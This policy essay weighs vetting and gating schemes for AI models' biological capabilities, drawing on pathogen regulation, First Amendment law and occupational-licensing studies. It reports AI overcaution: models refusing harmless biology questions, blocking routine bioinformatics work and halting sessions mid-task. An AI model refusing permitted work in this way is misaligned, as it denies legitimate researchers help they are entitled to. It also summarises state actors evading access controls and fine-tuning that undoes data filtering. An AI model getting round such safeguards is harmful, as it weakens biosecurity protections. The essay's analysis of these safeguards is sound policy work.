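### How the US government controls pathogens

The Federal Select Agent Program, which relies on registered laboratories, named staff and FBI checks, has run for more than two decades. Its rules show how much an AI company would have to add to match it.

Each registration specifies the pathogens or toxins, the activities and the places it covers. A laboratory approved to study one bacterium can't start work on a different listed one without amending its registration. Registrations and individual approvals last three years at most. For most private organisations, the FBI also checks the people who own or control them, which makes it harder to hide behind a newly formed company.

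The organisation appoints a Responsible Official, who must pass the FBI check and have a physical presence at the site. This person makes sure that every registered space gets a yearly inspection and that staff correct any problems. The laboratory must record who enters the areas where it keeps the pathogens and immediately report any theft, loss or release. Government inspectors can arrive without notice and copy the records.

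The FBI checks for specific legal bars, including certain criminal charges and convictions, unlawful drug use, and suspected involvement in terrorism. It doesn't assess scientific ability. The regulations do require people with access to have suitable education, training or experience, but they don't specify a degree or licence. A technician with ten years in a containment laboratory can qualify without a doctorate. For the most dangerous pathogens, the organisation must also assess a person's suitability before giving them access and continue to assess it afterwards.

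AI companies' programmes broadly resemble the select agent programme. OpenAI's named lead has some of the Responsible Official's duties, and its 24-hour notice corresponds to the duty to report a theft. But the select agent rules have the force of law, and people who lose access can appeal to the government. An AI company also can't run an FBI check on its own authority, although a programme run jointly with the government might be able to arrange one.

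Even if AI companies copied the select agent rules in full, they would have less control over knowledge than the government has over germs. An inspector can discover that a vial is missing by comparing the freezer with the inventory, but a scientist can copy a model's answer without anything going missing.

### Hard cases

Independent researchers fit badly into these schemes. OpenAI wants a research purpose that matches an "institutional mission", and someone who works alone doesn't have an institution. Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 as available to vetted individuals and organisations, but by the release of Mythos 5.2 it described the current users as vetted organisations. Anthropic's cyber programme shows that a company can admit individuals if it gives them less access than it gives a red team. A biology version might let identified individuals use a model for moderately sensitive work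 and reserve the most dangerous topics for supervised laboratories.

Alternatively, a university or community laboratory could sponsor the independent researcher. But OpenAI's terms would make the sponsor liable for misuse, and few universities would accept that risk for someone they don't employ. If sponsors faced no real penalty, some would probably sell their approval. Even a researcher who finds a sponsor may have to prove the same things again to every AI company and DNA supplier. *Know Your Researcher Bio*, a hackathon paper, argues that this repetition burdens independent and poorly funded researchers most. It proposes a digital credential, recording one human-reviewed decision, that several providers could accept. Each provider would then depend on the quality of that review.

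A small company has a legal identity and a project, but may lack the staff who make institutional vetting worthwhile. In a biotech start-up with five employees, the founder might be the model's heaviest user, the named lead on insider threats and the person responsible for reporting misuse, including their own. The NIH rules bind institutions that receive NIH money for this kind of research, so a start-up that relies on private investors may not need a biosafety committee. It could hire an outside committee and security firm, which costs money but gives the AI company an independent person to talk to. It would also have to describe its plans to a possible competitor. Anthropic's *Early progress on accelerating drug development with Claude* (2026) announced the company's own drug discovery efforts, a month after Deutscher's *Anthropic opens AI-powered biology research lab* (2026) reported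 on its new laboratory.

Sham companies are the hardest case, because registering a business is cheap and a malicious applicant can copy a real biotech's website and project description. In the 1990s, Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that carried out the Tokyo subway attack, used companies it controlled to buy supplies for its weapons programme. AI companies already face large-scale deception from people trying to copy their models' abilities, who often use thousands of fake accounts.

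How well vetting catches sham companies depends on the evidence the AI company asks for. Suppose that 95% of honest applicants and 90% of malicious ones can produce a business registration. Requiring one barely changes the odds that an accepted applicant is malicious. Now suppose that 60% of honest applicants but only 6% of malicious ones can show two years of published research or completed client work. Requiring that evidence cuts the odds to a tenth of what they were, but turns away 40% of honest applicants, many of them new companies. Anthropic's cyber programme tries to get some of this benefit while turning away fewer honest applicants. It accepts several kinds of evidence and prefers sources that its staff can check independently. But accepting more kinds of evidence also gives a sham company more chances to find one it can fake.

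A stated purpose is also hard to judge. *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI that could have supported* (Ortutay, 2026) describes a request for help writing a funding application for research that would have made chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, spread more easily and evade immunity better. Anthropic blocked the request and reported it among attempts that could have supported biological weapons. Yet a reviewer would normally accept a grant application as proof of a legitimate project. Some scientists defend research that makes viruses more dangerous as a way to prepare for pandemics, and a biosafety committee might well approve it. A company that vets projects therefore has to decide which research is too dangerous to help with, beyond confirming that a project exists, and it needs biologists on its own staff to do that.

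Inspectors would catch some shams that a review of paperwork would miss, because a company that claims to develop gene therapies should have a laboratory, staff and deliveries. Visiting every applicant would be expensive, but visiting only the few that want the least restricted access would be affordable. A visit couldn't establish whether a company that does all its work on computers is genuine, since an honest start-up may also consist of three people and some laptops. The AI developer could give such companies access in stages and review flagged conversations itself until the customer had built up a record.

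## The case against gates

Vetting schemes, whether they check licences, employers or projects, need someone to decide who gets dangerous help from a model. Two groups reject this approach for opposite reasons. Supporters of broad access think a gate hurts honest users more than attackers, so they would have models answer nearly everyone. Supporters of withholding think attackers will get through any gate, so they would make sure nobody can get the dangerous help.

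### What false blocks cost

In September 2026 the researchers Bede Constantinides and Joshua Quick asked several models about a method for removing human cells from a patient's sample so that a laboratory can study the microbes in it. They published the results on the blog bede.im as *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026). Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, but the older Opus 5 and four open-weight models answered. Quick, who had written the question, scored Opus 5's answer at 75% and the open-weight models' answers at between 60% and 85%. One of the two best answers cost five cents. A single question can't show how often Opus 5.5 refuses harmless requests, but this refusal can hardly have protected anyone. Constantinides also finds the blocks erratic. In one week, Opus refused a test question about the structure of DNA but freely discussed the genomes of disease-causing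 viruses.

OpenAI's customers have similar complaints. In *Codex becoming unusable for biology and bioinf research*, a post on the company's forum, csernab describes weeks of blocks on ordinary work such as debugging code and summarising papers. The user thought that OpenAI's vetted access programme was open only to Americans, or at least hard for an individual to join. *‘Access versus catastrophe’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some users of Anthropic's Fable 5 had sessions stop in the middle of a task, which can waste far more time than a refused question. *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (Teran, 2026), which draws on expert interviews for NTI, found that safeguards often restrict benevolent use. None of this measures how much legitimate work the safeguards disrupt overall, and people whose work went smoothly had less reason to complain.

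The best figure for the case against gates is the 85% cut in biology blocks after Anthropic retrained the Fable 5 classifier. If the new classifier still catches what Anthropic wants it to catch, then two months after launch the company was willing to answer roughly 85 of every 100 requests it had first blocked. Anthropic defends the broad early version by saying that waiting for a more precise one would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months. That decision helped programmers and lawyers but hurt people with biology questions. The retraining reduced blocks without checking anyone's credentials, which suggests trying better classifiers first.

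False blocks will nearly always outnumber blocked attacks, because attackers are rare. Suppose 10 in every million biology requests come from people who mean harm, and a classifier blocks nine of them along with 2% of the harmless requests. It blocks about 20,000 harmless requests, or more than 2,000 for each dangerous one it blocks.

That may still be a good trade. If each false block wastes $5 of someone's time, the total cost is $100,000, or about $11,000 per dangerous request blocked. If a pandemic would cost $10 trillion, that is worth paying if blocking one dangerous request lowers the chance of a pandemic by at least about one in a billion. Supporters of broad access can reply that a false block costs far more than $5 when it delays a medicine, and that a block achieves nothing if the attacker can get the answer from an open-weight model.

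### Defending society instead

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a more ambitious argument for broad access. They contrast nonproliferation, which means keeping powerful AI in few hands, with resilience, which means making society better at preventing and absorbing harm, whoever has the AI. They consider nonproliferation hard to enforce because the knowledge needed to build models spreads and the cost falls. They also think it makes society brittle, because if everyone's safety depends on a few companies keeping control of their models, a single leak can undo it.

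Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that a model can distinguish harmful uses of its help from harmless ones. The same persuasive email could serve a marketer or a fraudster, so Narayanan and Kapoor would put the main defences elsewhere, such as in the software that scans incoming email. The equivalents in biology would include screening DNA orders, detecting outbreaks early and making vaccines faster. These defences would also work against attackers who never used AI, and some would help against natural outbreaks.

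The United States still lacks some of the defences that are supposed to make broad access safe. In February 2026 Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill that would require DNA suppliers to screen orders and verify customers, replacing a voluntary system. This is also a gate, but it restricts materials and leaves knowledge open. Teran reports that analysts see a weakness in the bill because it relies on comparing orders with known dangerous sequences, and AI tools can design sequences that work but don't resemble any of those. So broad access to AI could weaken one of these defences.

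Biology is also a hard case for resilience because its vulnerabilities are slow to fix. A software company can send a fix to millions of computers overnight, but a vaccine has to be designed, tested and manufactured, and then people have to take it. Teran considers biological vulnerabilities drastically harder to patch than those in software. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) describes a survey of more than 100 national security experts, in which 70% thought that AI meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a bioweapon, or will within two to three years. They saw the main threat as AI making this easier for less-skilled actors and states, the kind of actors a gate might stop.

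The survey records opinions and doesn't measure the danger. Still, governments need years to build the defences, and models improve every few months. A government can fund outbreak detection while AI companies keep their gates, so resilience seems a strong reason to spend more on public health and a weaker reason to remove restrictions before that spending has any effect.

### Free speech and a compulsory gate

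In the United States, the First Amendment restrains the government but not private companies, so it doesn't stop OpenAI from refusing to discuss viruses with a customer. If a law ordered OpenAI to refuse, the company could challenge it, and perhaps its users could too. It may be less clear who is restricting access when officials help choose who gets it, as in Anthropic's programme for biologists. A rejected applicant could argue that the government had made the decision.

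States used to defend some limits on what professionals tell clients by arguing that "professional speech" deserves less First Amendment protection. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), which concerned a California law that made crisis pregnancy centres give clients certain information. The Court did accept weaker protection when a state requires businesses to disclose factual, uncontroversial information, or regulates conduct in ways that affect speech only incidentally.

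The Supreme Court's ruling in *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026) strengthened the objection. Colorado had banned licensed counsellors from trying to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity. Kaley Chiles, a counsellor who only talks with clients, challenged the ban as it applied to her. The Court held 8–1 that the ban discriminated between viewpoints, and sent the case back to the lower courts, which it said should have examined the ban more rigorously. Bloomberg Law's *Chiles Alters Trajectory for Professional Speech Cases* (2026) predicts that the ruling will affect more than conversion therapy laws, and a critic on SCOTUSblog asks whether states can still regulate any professional speech effectively.

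Suppose Congress required AI companies to refuse advanced virology help to anyone without a doctorate. If a court treated the model's answers as speech, this law would restrict speech based on its subject. Courts generally apply strict scrutiny to such laws, which means the government must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Preventing a pandemic is surely a compelling interest, but the law looks poorly tailored because it would turn away many harmless people and admit a dangerous person with a doctorate. A rule that covered only a few topics and required checks of identity and purpose would probably be easier to defend.

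The government could find some support in *Chiles*. The majority said that licensing laws have traditionally set qualifications, which it distinguished from dictating a professional's point of view. A credential gate sets a qualification without taking sides in a debate. Justice Elena Kagan, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, added that a law restricting a subject without favouring a viewpoint would raise a harder question, at least in healthcare.

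However, licensing laws apply to people who practise a profession, and someone who asks how a virus works isn't practising one. Colorado also conceded that unlicensed life coaches could lawfully give the advice it had forbidden Chiles, a licensed counsellor, to give. A credential gate would instead restrict people without a licence.

Laws sometimes survive strict scrutiny. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Court closely examined a law against giving training and expert advice to foreign terrorist groups, and upheld it. To rely on a published rule, an applicant would need a law that forced companies to serve everyone with the right credential. The free-speech objection could also count against that law, since *NIFLA* was about a law that compelled people to speak.

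How this applies to software is uncertain. The majority and Kagan opinions in *Chiles* concern a person talking with clients and don't mention AI. An AI company could argue that it decides what its model will answer much as a publisher decides what to print, and users could claim a right to receive the information. The government could reply that a model designing a virus is doing laboratory work, and that the government may regulate such work as conduct. That reply seems weak when the model explains how viral shells assemble, but much stronger when an AI agent designs a shell and orders the DNA.

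### Why some would withhold the capability from everyone

In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed five cases in which people had used its models in ways that could help develop biological weapons. It did not think they showed that an attack was imminent, but Bettelheim and Owens quote its conclusion that state actors of concern "routinely evade our access controls". Anthropic took this as a reason to check accounts and institutions more carefully. Someone who favours withholding would doubt that better checks can keep out a government that is willing to forge documents or recruit staff.

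Even if each approved user is very unlikely to cause a failure, a programme with many users can have a high chance of at least one. Let *p* be the chance that an approved user misuses the model or loses control of the account in a given year. If *n* users are independent of each other, the chance of at least one such failure is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With a *p* of 1 in 10,000 and 5,000 users, that is about 39% a year. Most failures would do no serious harm, as when a thief takes over an account to get free computing power.

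Companies have rarely withheld a model completely. When Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from general release in April 2026, Teran called it the first such decision by a major AI company since OpenAI briefly held back GPT-2 in 2019. But Anthropic gave the model to vetted cybersecurity partners, and reports of unauthorised access followed within days.

### Models that never learned the material

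A language model learns biology mainly from its training text, so a developer can try removing the dangerous text before training. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several models from scratch. Each was small compared with leading models, with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned).

The researchers filtered the text in two stages. A program flagged documents that contained at least two terms from a list related to biological threats, which came to about 8% of the main training set. A small classifier then removed the flagged documents it labeled dangerous. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed everything the program had flagged. The two-stage filter used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

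The test used multiple-choice questions about dual-use biology, excluding those that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. The filtered models did no better than chance when they had to judge each possible answer separately. They showed no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

Filtering also held up well against tampering. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it further, and existing safeguards generally fail within several hundred steps of this training. The filtered models substantially resisted 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens (short pieces of text) related to biological threats. But the attack took only about 17 hours on two high-end chips, and a determined group could afford much more computing time.

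The filter worked much less well when the researchers gave a model the missing information. Filtered models could answer questions about a scientific paper when its abstract was in front of them. An additional safeguard that disrupts a model's processing of harmful material helped, but none of the defences withstood further training combined with supplied text. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a model adds little if its user could have found the same text with a search engine. That seems right for a single fact, but a much stronger model might connect a hundred papers that its user couldn't understand.

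The filtering also had a drawback that the tests of general ability didn't measure. Those tests left out virology and medical genomics because both subjects overlapped with the material the researchers wanted to remove. The questions about dangerous knowledge included some on viruses that carry genes into cells, the field of the virologist who asked about viral shells. If the filtering removed this knowledge, the model would be of little help to a gene therapist.

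O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could put the removed knowledge in a separate database and let the model use it only for trusted users. This brings back the gate in a safer form, because a thief who copied the model wouldn't get the database with it.

### Restricting the data

Tests on specialised biological models have found a similar weakness. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, left out the viruses that infect complex organisms such as humans, and the model performed poorly on tasks involving human viruses. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) reports that some of its contributors later trained the model further on genomes from human viruses. It became better at predicting viral sequences it hadn't seen and which coronavirus variants would escape immunity. Leaving out data therefore protects a downloadable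 model only while attackers can't get the data themselves.

This is a reason to restrict the data as well. More than 100 researchers endorsed a statement on preventing the misuse of biological AI after a 2025 conference marking 50 years since the Asilomar meeting on genetic engineering, as Bloomfield, Black and colleagues (2026), in *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, recount. NTI, whose Jaime Yassif signed it, describes the statement as a call for a wide range of technical and policy measures. A smaller team, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, then proposed five levels of control for new data:

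| Level | Data | Condition for access |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Nearly all biological data | None |
| 1 | Sequences and structures of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access, with records of use |
| 2 | Traits such as host range, in viruses that could cause animal pandemics | Accredited identity |
| 3 | Traits such as transmissibility, in viruses likely to infect humans | Approval of the particular use |
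| 4 | Changes that make potential pandemic viruses worse than known natural strains | Screening in advance |

At the top two levels, scientists would run their software on a secure computing system and take away only results that had passed a check. Approved scientists could access data at every level, so this proposal isn't a ban. It moves the gate from people who use AI models to the far smaller group who need the data, which means each application could get more attention. New structures of the viral shells used in gene therapy would presumably fall under level 1.

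The restrictions would slow some research. Bloomfield and colleagues note that committees at the US National Institutes of Health can take months to decide who may see human genetic data, and that some scientists find the decisions arbitrary. They therefore want guaranteed deadlines, independent appeals and an exemption for any pathogen causing a major outbreak.

The proposal by Bloomfield and colleagues would also leave existing data unrestricted. That is realistic, because nobody can recall data that has reached the open web, as Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) notes. But the restrictions would then limit future models more than current ones. Some models already predict from sequences alone how well a virus will spread or survive, and Bloomfield and colleagues accept that they would have to revise their restriction levels if models learned enough from less restricted data.

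### What vaccine and defence work would lose

Withholding these capabilities from everyone would take useful tools away from people who fight disease. Claude Mythos Preview solved 30% of a set of biological data problems that had defeated a panel of experts, according to Teran. Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* reported that the first approved customers for OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind included the vaccine maker Moderna and the drug company Amgen. It also noted that no drug designed entirely by AI had yet passed the final stage of clinical trials. Supporters of withholding can fairly say that much of the benefit is still a forecast, but so is the catastrophe they want to prevent.

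The most dangerous abilities are often the ones that defenders need. A model that predicts which mutations let a coronavirus escape immunity could help an attacker choose a mutation or help a vaccine designer prepare for the next variant. Withholding the model from both stops the attacker only if the attacker has no other source. According to Anthropic, US intelligence agencies think that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. A state that can train its own model would keep the ability while vaccine makers elsewhere lost it.

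Narrower tools could preserve some of the benefit. Bettelheim and Owens report that some experts prefer systems built for one research purpose, such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, over agents that plan and act by themselves. Alternatively, a government could reserve the strongest model for a few defence laboratories, which would still be a gate but would admit very few people. With 50 users instead of 5,000, the yearly chance of a failure in the earlier example drops from 39% to about 0.5%.

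## Does licensing raise the quality of work?

A credential gate could make AI-assisted biology safer even if it stopped no attackers, because trained people may cause fewer accidents. Occupational licensing gives a rough test of that idea. Most economists who have studied licences, in jobs from dentistry to plumbing, found that stricter rules made no detectable difference to quality. But the strongest study of a new licence found that it saved lives, so the differences between that case and the others matter.

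### How economists isolate the effect of a licence

States that license a job differ in many other ways from states that don't, so simply comparing the two groups is misleading. Economists usually rely on states having adopted the same rule in different years. Suppose maternal deaths fall from 700 to 560 per 100,000 births in a state that starts licensing midwives, and from 700 to 600 over the same years in a state that doesn't. The second state shows roughly what would have happened in the first without licensing. The economist therefore attributes the difference between 600 and 560, a reduction of about 7%, to licensing.

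This works only if the two states would otherwise have followed the same path. They may not have, because legislatures choose when to license. CLEAR's *New NBER paper*, a notice from an association of licensing regulators, reports that the economist Morris Kleiner and his co-authors have studied US licensing rules from 1870 to 2020 as the product of political incentives. If a state licensed midwives in the same year that it cleaned up its water, researchers could credit the licence with preventing deaths that the cleaner water prevented. They can check whether deaths were already falling faster before the law passed. They can also check whether the law appears to have reduced deaths it couldn't have affected, such as those from malaria.

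Another method is to compare neighbouring counties on either side of a state line, which often have similar economies but different licensing rules. Its weakness is that customers and workers can cross the line, so a rule in one state may also affect the other.

Quality is harder to measure than wages or prices. Haas-Wilson's *Quality and Provider Choice* uses an unusually good measure of how well contact lenses were fitted, an index of seven eye conditions that badly fitted lenses can cause. But patients had chosen who fitted their lenses, and those who chose ophthalmologists differed from the others in ways that made the ophthalmologists' work look better than it was.

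### Midwives and maternal deaths

*Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (Anderson, Brown and colleagues, 2020) covers the years from 1900 to 1940, when 22 US states and at least a dozen cities began to require midwives to have a licence. At the start of this period most women gave birth at home, with one doctor or midwife responsible for both mother and baby. This makes it much easier to connect a death with the quality of care than in a modern hospital. Anyone could work as a midwife before these laws, so the study measures the effect of introducing licensing.

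Puerperal fever, an infection that birth attendants could carry on their hands and clothes, killed the most mothers. Doctors blamed midwives for it, but studies at the time found that mothers died at higher rates with a doctor than with a trained midwife. Many midwives, however, had no training.

Anderson and colleagues compared maternal death rates within each state before and after its licensing law, allowing for nationwide changes. Licensing reduced maternal deaths by 7–8%, though the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 12%. The average over the period was 648 deaths per 100,000 live births, and in one version of the calculation the laws prevented about 44 of those deaths.

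Midwives attended only about 40% of births before the First World War. If the laws did nothing for doctors' patients, the whole 7.3% reduction in deaths came from midwives' patients, whose deaths fell by about 18% (7.3 ÷ 0.4). This calculation assumes that the two groups of mothers had similar death rates and that the laws didn't change how many women used a midwife. Anderson and colleagues call the second assumption a strong one.

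Several checks support the main result. Maternal deaths were not already falling faster in states that were about to pass a law. The estimate barely changed when the researchers accounted for women's suffrage, the licensing of doctors, federal spending on maternal health, and the quality of water and milk. The laws had no clear effect on deaths from malaria, influenza or tetanus. Tetanus is an especially useful check because unclean surgery could cause it, so a general improvement in hygiene should have reduced tetanus deaths too. The researchers also found no signs that doctors and midwives were hiding maternal deaths by recording them under other causes.

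The effect also seemed to grow, from about 6–7% in the first couple of years to 8–11% after five years or more. Economists have since found that this kind of calculation can give wrong estimates when effects grow, because it partly compares states with newer laws to states with older ones. Here the error would probably understate the laws' effect.

A separate analysis of 539 towns and cities found a reduction of about 7% once the researchers allowed each place its own trend, though that estimate is statistically weaker. Licensing was also associated with a fall of about 3% in infant deaths, but this evidence is weaker too, because many other public health campaigns were trying to save infants in the same years.

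Licensing laws could have harmed mothers who could no longer find or afford a midwife. The estimate includes these mothers because it counts every maternal death, whoever attended the birth, so the laws prevented more maternal deaths than they caused. Professional midwives don't seem to have become scarcer, although nobody counted the relatives and neighbours who helped at births without calling themselves midwives.

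States varied enormously in what they required. Mississippi judged applicants on their character, cleanliness, intelligence and reputation for calling a doctor to difficult cases. California wanted a diploma from a recognised school of midwifery and a pass in a state examination. Anderson and colleagues sorted the laws into three groups:

| What the state required | States | Estimated change in maternal deaths |
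| --- | --- | --- |
| Basic instruction from a public health nurse or county health officer | 8 | −5% |
| An examination | 5 | −5% |
| Graduation from a school of midwifery, or in some places supervised deliveries instead | 5 | −13% |

The differences between the groups could be due to chance, so they aren't good evidence that schooling works more than twice as well as a short course. But even the lightest requirements seem to have saved lives. The fall was about 9% in urban areas, where many accounts suggest officials enforced the laws more strictly, and under 4% in rural areas, where it could be due to chance.

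### Making an existing licence stricter

Most other studies examine what happens when a state makes an existing licence harder to get or gives licence holders less freedom. Their results are much less encouraging.

Kleiner and Kudrle (2000), in *Does Regulation Affect Economic Outcomes?*, studied the effect of dental licensing by comparing the teeth of US Air Force recruits. Recruits are a useful group to study because they include people who rarely saw a dentist as well as those who went every six months. According to Anderson and colleagues' summary, recruits who grew up in the strictest states had no better teeth than those from states with looser rules, while basic dental services cost more in strict states. An earlier study of naval recruits by Sidney Carroll and Robert Gaston also found little effect on oral hygiene. Both studies compare places that differ in other ways, such as how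 much sugar children eat. These differences could hide a small benefit from licensing, but are less likely to hide a large one.

Kleiner, Marier, Park and Wing (2016) studied nurse practitioners, who have advanced training and can do some of a doctor's work. Some states let them prescribe controlled medicines and others did not. The restriction had no detectable effect on infant mortality, but it raised the price of a routine check-up for a child by 3–16%. Infant mortality is a blunt measure here, because very few babies' survival depends on whether a nurse can prescribe a controlled medicine. *Competitive Effects of Scope of Practice Restrictions* (Markowitz and colleagues, 2017) used outcomes more closely related to the work. It studied rules that require certified nurse-midwives to practise under a doctor's supervision. The rules made no detectable difference to birth weight, length of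 pregnancy or injuries during birth, but they made Caesarean sections more likely.

Joshua Angrist and Jonathan Guryan (2008) looked at US states that require teachers to pass a standardised test. A test should exclude the weakest applicants, but the time and money it takes could put off good applicants who have other options. Angrist and Guryan found higher teacher pay in states with tests but no sign of better teachers. They judged quality by teachers' educational backgrounds, such as the colleges they had attended, so the study can't show whether pupils learned more.

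John Barrios (2022) studied the "150-hour rule", which requires certified public accountants to complete 150 hours of college credit, roughly a year more than a normal degree. States adopted it at different times. The rule reduced the number of people entering the profession, deterring strong candidates as well as weak ones. Accountants who qualified under it did no better in their later careers than those who qualified without the extra year. In Leland's model, a higher standard removes the worst practitioners. Barrios's result suggests that a standard may not do this when it requires extra time in college, because a talented person gives up at least as much as a mediocre one to meet it.

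Anderson and colleagues describe two studies with positive results. A 2011 study by Joseph Hotz and Mo Xiao found that state regulation of childcare reduced the number of childcare centres but raised the quality of their care. A 2005 study by Marc Law and Sukkoo Kim found fewer deaths from appendicitis in states with stricter rules for doctors. Law and Kim thought this was their most convincing result, because appendicitis strikes more or less at random. But they had data for only three years, each a decade apart, so other changes in medicine could explain some of the result.

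Most reviews of the wider literature have found little evidence that licensing raises quality. In a review for the US Federal Trade Commission, Cox and Foster concluded that well-designed licensing can protect health and safety, but that many restrictions don't appear to raise quality. The Mercatus Center, a free-market institute that campaigns against licensing, told legislators that licensing does little for either safety or quality. These conclusions fit the dental and accounting studies well but the midwifery evidence badly, and they probably shouldn't guide a decision about work that nobody regulates yet.

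### Licences and online reviews

Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues (2024), in *Consumer Protection in an Online World*, studied licensing on a large website where Americans hire people to repair or improve their homes, and where customers have other ways to judge quality. According to *Research*, an article in the construction magazine JLC, the data cover more than a million requests in 2015 for hundreds of types of job. A customer describes the job and professionals respond with offers. The customer can then compare prices and reviews and see whether the website has verified a professional's licence.

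Professionals with verified licences may differ from those without, so the researchers compared how often the same person won jobs before and after their licence appeared on their profile, which happened only once the website had verified it. The licence mattered little to customers compared with reviews and price. A separate survey of people who had hired someone, not limited to users of the website, had similar results. Some evidence also suggests that customers treat reviews and licences as substitutes, in which case a verified licence would most help newcomers who have no reviews.

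Customers may still value licences. Some may assume that anyone who offers to rewire a house is already licensed, so they would learn nothing new from a badge.

Farronato and colleagues then compared states and occupations with stricter and looser rules. They found less competition and higher prices where the rules were stricter, but customers there gave similar ratings and were no more likely to use the website again.

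Customers can see whether a bedroom has been painted well, so their ratings are a reasonable measure of quality. Ratings are a poor measure for electrical work, because a customer who gives five stars to a tidy new socket can't see a loose connection behind the wall. The finding is strong evidence that stricter licensing doesn't make customers happier, but weak evidence about rare, hidden dangers, the kind that matter in biology.

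### What people do when they can't hire a professional

Licensing can improve the work of everyone who holds a licence and still make the public less safe. Suppose 100 households need rewiring. Without licensing, they all hire electricians, and 5% of the jobs are dangerous, leaving five dangerous homes. Licensing reduces that rate to 2%, but it also raises prices, so 20 households do the work themselves, and 20% of those jobs are dangerous. There are now about 1.6 dangerous homes among the 80 that hired an electrician and four among the other 20, for a total of about 5.6 instead of five.

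Economists sometimes call this the "Cadillac effect", after Friedman's comparison. If the law allowed only Cadillacs, the average car would be excellent, but many people would have to walk. Econlib's *Timmons on Occupational Licensing* points out that studies of average quality can miss the people who lose access to a service. For AI, the most important version of this problem is that people who lose access to regulated models turn to unregulated ones.

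In their classic study, *Occupational Restrictions and the Quality of Service Received*, Carroll and Gaston (1981) found that more people died from electric shocks in places where licensing had reduced the number of electricians. They attributed this to do-it-yourself wiring. Empower Mississippi's *Does occupational licensing protect the public?* reports some supporting evidence from plumbing, as shops sold more plumbing supplies per house in places with fewer plumbers. Fung's *Licensed to Kill?* reports that the seven states with the strictest rules for electricians had up to ten times the national average of accidental electrocutions.

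Evidence from naval and Air Force recruits doesn't support the claim that stricter dental licensing worsens dental hygiene, and the claim that stricter electrician licensing leads to more electrocutions is also weaker than it sounds. Opponents of licensing often treat such claims as settled. In *Electrician Licensing In Missouri*, an article for a free-market think tank, Stokes says flatly that "it is true" that stricter areas have more electrocutions, and that stricter dental rules lead to worse dental hygiene for the same reason.

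The electrician study compares different places instead of following one place as its rules change. A rural state may have few electricians because people live far apart, and more electrocutions because farmers work near power lines. Accidental electrocutions are also rare. A small state that averages three a year could easily record six in one year and one in the next, so a tenfold difference between states may be partly due to chance. A count of electrocutions can also include electricians killed at work, whose deaths have nothing to do with amateur wiring.

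*Life, limbs, and licensing* (Kleiner and Park, 2014), a later study, followed states over time, but measured injuries to electricians instead of harm to householders. It covered 1992 to 2007, when the number of states that licensed electricians rose from 38 to 45. State licensing had no significant effect on the injury rate. Stricter requirements were associated with more reported injuries, which Kleiner and Park suspected was because licensing makes employers keep better records.

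They also found far fewer injuries where electricians had to pass a practical exam, but this result disappeared when the researchers included all the licensing requirements at once. Their table lists only Alabama and Arizona as requiring a practical exam, and neither state changed its rule during the period. So the result can't come from comparing injuries before and after a state introduced the exam.

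Displacement in general is better supported than the electrocution figures. In *Does Occupational Licensing Reduce Value Creation on Digital Platforms?*, Blair and Fisher analysed 21 million observations from another home-services website and found that professionals accept fewer customer requests when a task requires a licence. Some of the customers they turn down presumably find someone else, while others wait, give up or do the job themselves. None of these studies measured how many customers chose each option or how dangerous the do-it-yourself work was.

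### Why midwifery was different

The most obvious difference is how much training people already had. Many midwives in 1900 had none, and some of the most useful things they could learn were simple, such as washing their hands. The accountants Barrios studied already needed a degree before the rule added a fifth year. Anderson and colleagues make a similar distinction between introducing a licence in an unregulated market and adjusting one that already exists. Similarly, in Leland's model a low standard helps and a high one can do harm. So the dental and accounting studies provide little evidence about whether a first, basic requirement would work.

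The midwifery laws also provided training. In South Carolina, midwives learned basic cleanliness, the signs of a complication and what not to do, and then had to attend four births under a nurse's supervision. By contrast, the Air Force and accounting studies concern people who had already spent years in education, and the tests in Angrist and Guryan's study screened teachers without teaching them much.

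Training can also improve outcomes without a licence. In Zambia, teaching traditional birth attendants about hygiene and resuscitation greatly reduced newborn deaths from infection or lack of oxygen in the first week. In Norway between 1887 and 1921, a 10% rise in the number of trained midwives went with a 13% fall in maternal deaths. These results, both cited by Anderson and colleagues, suggest that much of the benefit of the US laws came from the instruction, and that the ban on unlicensed midwives helped mainly by making people attend. The ban may still have mattered a good deal, since free classes alone would probably not have reached everyone who needed them. The laws' stronger results in cities, where enforcement was stricter, are consistent with that.

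Finally, licences should help more where failures are rare, serious and hard to trace to the person responsible, because reputation works badly there. A pregnant woman choosing a midwife in 1900 could ask her neighbours, but most births went well whoever attended them. If one midwife lost three mothers in every thousand and another lost six, nobody could see the difference in the twenty births that each attended in a year. A homeowner hiring a contractor in 2015, by contrast, could read dozens of reviews from people who had seen the finished work.

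### Accidents in AI-assisted biology

In *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* (2026), from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, Bhuvana Sudarshan and Rebecca Hersman argue that discussions of AI and biology focus too much on deliberate attacks and neglect accidents. Laboratory accidents are frequent and usually do less damage than a successful attack would. AI lets more people attempt advanced experiments and lets each person attempt more of them, so the total number of accidents could rise even if each experiment is as safe as before.

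GovAI is particularly concerned about "gray zone" users, such as hobbyists, newcomers and poorly funded laboratories. These users have no clear intention to cause harm, but they may work with dangerous material without biosafety staff or proper equipment. It proposes that AI companies require biosafety certifications or assurances before giving anyone managed access to models with sufficiently high-risk biological abilities.

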